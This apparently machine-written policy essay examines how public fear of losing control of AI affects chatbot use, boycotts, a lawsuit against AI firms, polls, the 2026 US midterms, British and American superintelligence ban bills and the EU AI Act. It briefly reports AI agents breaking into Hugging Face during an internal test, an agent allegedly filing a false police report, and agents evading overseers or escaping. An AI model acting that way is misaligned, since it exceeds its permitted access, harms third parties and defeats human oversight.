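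Some people who fear for human survival still use AI, but the fear could make people use it less. The best evidence comes from Britain. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed a government survey of 9,172 people in 2023 and 2024. About 21 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap between men and women was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on society. Such worry was one of the best predictors of whether women used AI, but a weaker predictor for men.

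The survey questioned different people each year, so it can't show whether individuals used AI less after becoming worried. It also asked about dangers such as harm to mental health and the environment, not loss of control. Someone who thinks chatbots damage mental health has a personal reason to avoid them, but someone who fears a takeover may not.

Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* found the opposite pattern in a poll of 2,203 American adults in April 2023, about two weeks after an open letter called for a pause on advanced AI. Seven in ten regular AI users were concerned that AI posed an existential threat, compared with just over three in five of all adults. Nearly two-thirds of users supported a pause, compared with slightly more than half of the public. Morning Consult suggested that users worried more because they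 had seen AI make things up. But two-thirds of adults had never used an AI tool, so the users were early adopters who may also have followed AI news more closely. Now that about half the country uses chatbots, the pattern may have disappeared. No one appears to have published a newer comparison of AI use between people who fear losing control of AI and people who don't.

### Why worried people keep using it

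The benefits of using AI are immediate and personal. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30 per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users feel more productive. Extinction would affect everyone, but asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't noticeably raise a person's own chance of dying. Many people may also see no connection between a helpful chatbot and the future systems they fear.

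Even personal drawbacks don't seem to put many people off. Rainie and Anderson found that 51 per cent of users felt lazy at least some of the time when using chatbots, and 39 per cent thought they were becoming too dependent on them. Yet weekly use had risen by 13 percentage points since early 2025.

Some people have little choice about using AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 38 per cent of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but not how many are required to. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) found that frequent users wanted the most money in return for giving up generative AI, and that people who used it at work also tended to want more. That could be because AI makes their work easier, or because they fear for their jobs without it. Avoiding AI altogether is also difficult when search engines put AI summaries above their results, and six in ten Americans say they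 read these summaries.

A Norwegian survey from March 2025 suggests that people can adopt AI without believing its makers' promises. OsloMet's *An out-of-control race* (2025) reports that eight in ten Norwegians were concerned about disinformation, surveillance and fraud. Only 17 per cent found it credible that the technology companies' plans would benefit society, 38 per cent were sceptical, and the rest were undecided. The article suggests that people take up AI anyway because they don't want to fall behind. Dag Slettemeås, who led the study, says that people feel they are losing control and that AI comes to feel like an existential threat, but this is his interpretation, since the published figures mostly concern misuse and surveillance.

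Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, mostly found resignation, rather than the denial they had expected, when they interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Participants knew about threats to jobs and privacy but felt unable to do anything about them, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?"

Meier and colleagues also had participants rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 10, read about an imaginary crisis such as an AI system causing a blackout, and rate the statements again. Average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33, while agreement that AI companies need stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42. Both changes mostly remained when participants rated the statements a third time, after reading a newspaper headline.

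The researchers call these results preliminary. They chose participants for convenience, had no control group, and used only negative stories. Several published medians end in .5, which is impossible with 13 whole-number ratings, so at least one person's answers seem to be missing. None of the stories was about AI escaping control, and the study didn't measure how much participants used AI. Still, the study suggests that a person who keeps using AI may have noticed the danger and given up on changing it.

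### Why sales are a poor measure of worry

In an example with invented figures, Ruth, the imagined nurse, pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 a month to her, a net gain of $360 a year. The chatbot has 100 million subscribers, and if they all cancelled for a year, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would fall by one percentage point, with each cancellation contributing equally. Ruth would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which implies that she values her life at $10 million.

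| | Ruth cancels alone | All 100 million cancel |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth gives up in a year | $360 | $360 |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| Value to Ruth of the lower risk to her own life | A tenth of a cent | $100,000 |

Ruth is better off keeping her subscription whatever the others do, but all of them would be far better off if everyone cancelled. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

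If Ruth came to believe that the danger was ten times as great, cancelling would be worth one cent to her, so she would still subscribe. A regulator looking at sales figures couldn't tell her apart from a customer who thinks there is no danger. Rising sales are therefore not evidence that people are unworried.

The result depends on Ruth counting only her own life. A 1-in-10-billion chance of saving 8 billion people saves 0.8 lives on average, so on these figures an altruistic Ruth should cancel. But she couldn't know that cancelling would have even this small effect, because investors and business customers might replace the lost money. An altruist who keeps paying may doubt that a boycott would work.

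The assumption that Ruth gains more than she pays is realistic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the value Americans get from generative AI substantially exceeds companies' US revenue from it. But unlike Ruth, most users have no subscription to cancel. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9 per cent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Consumer subscriptions bring in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and 20 per cent of Anthropic's, so a consumer boycott could hurt OpenAI much more than Anthropic.

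### Boycotts and switching

OpenAI has already faced a boycott, though loss of control over AI was not the organisers' main complaint. The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026, and its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders and to government use of AI, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military networks hours after the US government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the same deal. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on 28 February. Downloads fell by 13 per cent, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store.

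Consumers can therefore react within days to conduct they dislike, but how much this cost OpenAI is unclear. A 295 per cent rise means almost four times as many uninstalls, but it doesn't tell us how many people deleted the app, and deleting a free app doesn't itself reduce subscription revenue. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, had reported three weeks earlier that ChatGPT was already losing market share. In June it still had more than a billion monthly users, according to Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. By then QuitGPT was claiming that four million people had taken action. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, this count relies partly on website signatures and social media shares, so it isn't a count of cancellations.

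People who moved from ChatGPT to Claude were still supporting a company that builds some of the most advanced AI. Switching can reward the more careful developer and give the others a reason to improve, but it does little to address the worry that every developer is racing to build a system nobody can control.

Customers switch AI providers easily. Egan and colleagues found that the major providers keep only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers for a year, and that people care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all. But switching rises around major model releases, which suggests that many customers leave for a more capable model rather than a safer one.

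### Labels and safety ratings

Customers who would prefer a safer developer need a way to recognise one. A safety label could help, though it would not remove the collective-action problem. A car's crash-test rating mostly measures how well the car protects the people inside it, so buyers have a selfish reason to consider it. A rating for loss of control would describe a danger to everyone, so Ruth would have little selfish reason to pay more for a better score.

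Ruth might still use the rating to break a tie. Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly see AI services as close substitutes. If two chatbots cost the same and suit her equally well, even a tenth of a cent's worth of extra safety is a reason to choose the safer one. If millions of customers did the same, developers would have a commercial reason to compete on safety.

The rating would have to cover the company as well as the product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a label on the version of ChatGPT on sale would not have covered the problem. The Future of Life Institute has graded leading AI companies on safety, but it also campaigns against superintelligence, and some customers may prefer a grader without a position. The grader would need access to unreleased models and records of past incidents. Even then, customers might take the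 best grade to mean that a company was safe, when it might only mean that the company was less dangerous than its competitors.

A conjoint experiment with chatbots that differ in price, quality, privacy and safety grade could measure how much customers would give up for a better grade. A trial in a real app store would be more convincing, because people may say in a survey that they would pay more for safety than they actually would.

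### The consumer-protection lawsuit

A successful lawsuit could overcome the collective-action problem, because a court can order several companies to stop at once, regardless of what their customers do. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. They want a judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models.

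The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including AI systems improving themselves and the development of superintelligence. The day after they sued, no court had ruled on their claims and no defendant had filed a response.

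Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It also cites a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Other evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in and later cases, including one in which an AI agent allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

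These statements help show that the companies knew about the danger, but they don't prove that building the models is unlawful. Consumer-protection cases often accuse a company of hiding a danger, whereas these companies have discussed theirs in public. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. Even if the nonprofits won, an order against these companies would not stop developers elsewhere.

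The suit could also discourage the kind of warning it relies on. If a chief executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe can become evidence in court, company lawyers have a reason to advise against sharing one publicly. Publicly traded companies would still have to disclose serious risks in their filings to investors, but few consumers read those.

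## Whether awareness turns into regulation

The nonprofits suing AI companies want a judge to impose restrictions that Congress hasn't. In surveys, most people support regulation, but most seem to want something milder than the ban on superintelligence that campaigners are asking for.

### What people choose when they see the alternatives

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

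People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, or roughly 56% of the time versus 44%. They also preferred government control to company control, and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong.

The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. This fits the idea that people who learn of a danger want stricter rules. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured these perceptions without trying to change them, so a cautious temperament could explain both the perceptions and the preference. Whether people leaned left or right made no difference to the preference.

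Well-educated participants with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. Many legislators come from this group, so they may be more willing than their voters to accept risks from AI. But these participants also favored government control more than others did, which would make them more willing to regulate.

None of the proposals concerned superintelligence, and it is easy to choose "safety" when no trade-offs are stated. The results by country are also discouraging for a treaty on superintelligence, which would need China and the United States more than any other country. Chinese participants preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while participants in the other five countries preferred international rules. However, participants as a whole were more in favour of international rules for warfare than for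 the workplace or policing, so people might also favour them for a danger that threatens every country.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tests support for a ban more directly. In June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between approaches to the most advanced AI, two at a time.

| Choice | Preferred | Rejected | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards 78% | No regulation 8% | 14% |
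| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | Standards 66% | Ban 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban 63% | No regulation 17% | 20% |

The standards would require companies to prevent their models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The ban would cover systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The respondents came from opt-in panels, but the margins are so wide that a moderately skewed sample wouldn't change the ranking.

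In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The ban would have nearly the same effect, but only 21 per cent chose it when standards were also an option. Respondents may have expected the standards to achieve the same thing. Even so, campaigners and lobbyists could use answers from the same respondents to support opposing positions.

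A ban was most people's second choice, so people campaigning for a ban may have influence even if they never get one. If a legislature had to choose between a ban and doing nothing, the public would side with the campaigners. A serious proposal for a ban might also make mandatory standards look like a compromise.

In September, 86 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. The support is more convincing because the question included this drawback, though respondents may have thought it would affect only the companies. Only 30 per cent in the same poll wanted to stop work on powerful systems, so both surveys found a large majority for standards and a much smaller group for halting development.

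Most Americans already wanted more regulation before the break-ins of summer 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent thought in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Center's second survey, which ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the share was 68 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby clearly rose over the same period, from 49 to 61 per cent. More than 1,200 people answered both surveys, so a change of sample doesn't explain the rise.

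### From an opinion to a law

If two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation in the spring, a lack of public support can't explain why Congress had done so little. The obstacles must lie somewhere between the opinion and the law. Suppose Ruth, the imagined nurse, wants mandatory safety standards for AI. Her opinion can fail to have any effect at five stages:

1. **Salience.** She has to care about AI enough for it to compete with her rent and her hospital's staffing.
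2. **Votes.** The candidates on her ballot have to differ on AI, or she can't vote for what she wants.
3. **Party positions.** The winning party has to adopt the idea and find time for it.
4. **Lobbying.** The proposal has to survive companies and campaigners who care about its details far more than she does.
5. **Drafting.** Somebody has to describe what the law forbids in words that a court can apply.

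Social media is a discouraging precedent. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises an argument by the technology journalist Casey Newton that the debate about social media after the 2016 election never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation. Judges and juries have done most of the regulating instead. Almost everyone in Washington must have been aware of social media, so awareness alone was not enough.

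AI may have one advantage over other issues, because voters haven't yet divided as firmly along party lines. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

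Weak party divisions on AI make it easier for legislators to pass a bill together. They also give voters less reason to choose a party for its AI policy, so politicians may not expect to lose their seats if they ignore the subject.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats took both houses of Congress from the Republicans on 3 November. Journalists disagree about how much AI affected the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* says Democrats won partly by using voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

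Campaign spending is a rough test of whether awareness turns into regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs. Groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's political influence accounted for $44.4 million of that. The largest share of the rest came from the industry-backed fund Leading the Future, which lost all three competitive general-election races it entered.

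The Public First network, which relies heavily on money from Anthropic and supports binding rules, backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost. The Republicans should have done better if voters had been rewarding candidates for their views on AI safety, so party seems to have mattered far more.

Two other groups, which want to make AI-industry money a political liability, together targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. Gage warns that most were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, so the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the national swing. A swing towards Democrats can't explain the defeat of one of the ten, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat, but local causes could explain a single loss.

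Votes on data centres had a much more direct effect. Local communities in ten states voted on 41 measures, and the industry lost 40 of them. These votes avoided most of the obstacles to national legislation because the question was specific, the data centre was nearby, and voters didn't have to wait for a party to take up the issue.

Many people oppose data centres because of energy costs and other local effects, which have little to do with losing control of AI. But some may oppose them because they want AI regulation and the ballot didn't offer it. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them without any AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems would be subject to safety rules and job protections.

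A local ban does little about loss of control, because a company can build elsewhere. Federal law could do much more, and Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Such a bill would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

On the morning after the election, it looked as if Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which on those early figures would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

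Hashim thinks the defeat may make Trump more willing to sign a law on AI, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they don't want to upset the new Congress. Both are guesses, made only hours after the election, about how people will react to it. Trump had resisted calls for more oversight as recently as September. The election changed who can pass a law on AI, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January, so no law has changed yet.

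### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans on superintelligence within about two weeks of each other in September 2026. Out-Law News describes the British bill, which ControlAI drafted. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises the American bill.

| | Britain: Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | United States: Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
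|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Alex Sobel, Labour MP | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar |
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get round human authorities | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Rules for less advanced AI | Monitoring and limits on precursors | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place |
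| Penalties | Large fines or prison | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Action abroad | A duty to seek a global ban | International agreements and export controls |
| Status in early December 2026 | Before Parliament, without government support | Lapses in January unless Congress passes it first |

Superintelligence is hard to define in law. The American bill covers AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, so a court might decide that some models already on sale qualify. The British definition is narrower, but an inspector would have to judge whether a system could defeat human authorities without a real-world test. Either law would also have to come into force before anyone had built a superintelligence, so most of its practical effect would come from its rules on less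 advanced systems, and companies would probably fight hardest over those rules.

Sobel is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding regulation. The British bill therefore came out of the campaign to brief and recruit parliamentarians, and it didn't require anyone to vote differently. Such a campaign can get a bill written and introduced, but it can't supply the majority needed to pass it. Stan reports that 15 former ministers were among the signatories of a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government refused.

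Backbenchers' bills seldom become law without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that their sponsors often use them to raise awareness of an issue. A bill can therefore be an attempt to raise awareness as well as a result of it.

Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. According to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), the Commons chamber had never debated the regulation of advanced AI before 19 November, so the bill evidently wasn't debated on the 13th. Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, planned to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems.

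*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban had little chance in a Congress with Republican majorities. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Sanders and Casar can reintroduce it in January to a friendlier Congress, but many Democrats may prefer mandatory standards, as most voters do. The bill's supporters would then have to decide whether to accept standards as a first step or hold out for a ban.

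### What moved the British government

British ministers rejected the ban, but the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day Sobel introduced the bill. A month later, the government still hadn't agreed how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

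On 12 October the minister for AI announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Narayan told Parliament that the government couldn't rely only on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Ministers can set up such a team without new legislation, so it avoided most of the obstacles that had stopped the ban. But the team can respond only after an agent has escaped, and creating it gives nobody a power to prevent an escape.

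Burnham went further at a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to the transcript Byrne published that day, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister said that humans "have to remain in control of this technology" and set out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check their work. The technology should also do as much good as possible. The principles don't bind any company, and Burnham called them the start of a conversation that Britain would continue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

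Burnham attributed the change to conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, including Anthropic, and to a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute had written that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham didn't credit voters, but politicians have good reason to say that they follow experts rather than polls. After a September full of alarming headlines, public opinion may at least have made it safer for a prime minister to talk about losing control of AI.

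The institute dates from 2023, the year of the open letter and the statement on extinction. Burnham praised his predecessor Rishi Sunak for founding it. Public concern then faded, at least in YouGov's American polls, but the institute went on testing models. When ministers needed advice in 2026, it had more than 100 technical specialists.

### How loss of control entered European law

The European Union has gone further than either country, and it began before most of the public alarm about AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, and the negotiators added duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

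The Act's preamble mentions problems of control and of keeping AI aligned with human intent. The accompanying Code of Practice explicitly covers loss of control. It is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they are obeying the law. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can restrict a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the developer.

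This happened without Europeans having to vote on AI. Negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, six months before the next European election. They already had a bill to finish, so they could add loss of control with relatively little political difficulty. This suggests that a danger that suddenly attracts attention may be much more likely to enter the law if a suitable bill is already well advanced. But it is only one case, and the negotiators had other reasons to cover general-purpose models, including misuse and unfair competition.

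The incidents of summer 2026 occurred during testing, and the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a company in that position could argue that the Act didn't cover what its agents did. Legislators who were thinking mainly about products may not have foreseen a test that attacked another company.

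### Escaped agents and job applicants

Rules on loss of control and rules on everyday decisions need different things from different people, although politicians call both of them AI regulation.

| | Loss of control | Hiring, credit, health and policing |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | What the model is able to do | What somebody uses it for |
| Who has most of the duties | The developer | The employer, bank, hospital or police force, as well as the developer |
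| Typical duties | Evaluation before release, incident reports, obedience to an order to halt | Checks for bias, telling people that AI was involved, a way to appeal |
| Who can complain | Mostly inspectors, employees and other companies | The person who lost the job, loan or treatment |

Britain's current approach to regulating AI suits everyday decisions better than laboratory experiments. Lord Wood of Anfield told the House of Lords on 28 September that existing industry regulators oversee most AI at the point of use. A health regulator can investigate a diagnostic program in a hospital, but no regulator is responsible for an experiment inside an AI laboratory.

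The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties, lists ten gaps in British law on AI safety. The government has no legal right to examine a model, and developers don't have to report incidents or provide evidence of safety before release. No one has clear power to halt a dangerous release. The committee also wants controls on what companies do with models internally, which would cover the kind of test that the European law may miss. The government had not adopted the committee's recommendations when Burnham announced his principles, though several of the principles resemble them.

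Fear of takeover does not seem to have distracted Sobel from everyday harms, though he would be a likely example if it had that effect on legislators. Six days after introducing the ban, he launched a report on AI and human rights as chair of a parliamentary committee. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) recommends a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that people be told when AI has played a part in a decision about them and have some way to correct mistakes. The committee must have begun its work well before September, so the report shows that one politician can pursue both concerns, but not that one concern encouraged the other.

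The other British committee treated the two kinds of rule less equally. Its report devotes 14 pages to the ten gaps, which mostly concern advanced models, and two pages to digital rights. Page count is a crude measure, and this report, the first of a series, has "safety and security" in its title. But it illustrates how the two might compete for attention, since a committee can support both and still spend most of its time on one.

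Sanders and Casar propose a government department for AI, but their summary doesn't mention hiring, credit or health care. The bill requires the department to look for superintelligence, and that work could take up its first years, though it could take on the other subjects later.

European lawmakers first designed a law for everyday uses of AI and then added rules on loss of control, the opposite of the pattern critics fear. However, the duties for general-purpose models start before those for hiring, credit and policing, so much of the law's enforcement will apply to loss of control first.

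Whistleblower protections, like outside audits and liability, would serve both causes. They would help an engineer who reports an agent evading its overseers and one who reports a hiring program rejecting older applicants. But where the two causes need separate laws, a government could pass one on advanced models, announce that it has regulated AI, and postpone the rest.

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has yet passed a comprehensive law on advanced AI models or on the use of AI in hiring, credit and health, so there is little evidence of whether fear of takeover has changed which laws they pass. The best test will come if Congress passes a bill on advanced models in 2027. Researchers could then track what happens to proposals on the other uses, and whether legislators who supported the bill lose interest in them.

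### What nuclear power can and can't teach

Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, because the rules people want for nuclear plants change a great deal after an accident. Governments have also changed their policies after accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and imposed many new safety requirements. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to notify one another of serious nuclear accidents. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and shut the last one in 2023.

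Orders for new American reactors had collapsed in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so fear wasn't the only cause of the industry's decline. Public opinion probably had more effect because the industry was already in trouble. By contrast, use of AI is growing rapidly, and governments want AI companies' investment.

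American regulators could also act quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 because nuclear plants already needed a licence. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a general licence to develop an advanced AI model. If a serious AI accident happened tomorrow, the alarmed public would press governments to act while they still had to create many of the powers they needed. This is a practical reason to settle who can order a halt, and on what evidence, before the next incident.

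The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on the question of stopping the technology. A reactor takes years to build and can't be moved, while anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them to another country within hours. Germany could close its reactors whatever France did, and get electricity from other sources, including coal, which causes deadly air pollution. A country that gave up advanced AI would still face the danger from models built elsewhere, and might fall behind rivals that kept developing it.

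Nuclear regulators also learned much of what they know from accidents that most people survived. Legislators can learn about loss of control this way only from small failures, such as those of summer 2026, because nobody could write new rules after a loss of control in the strict sense.
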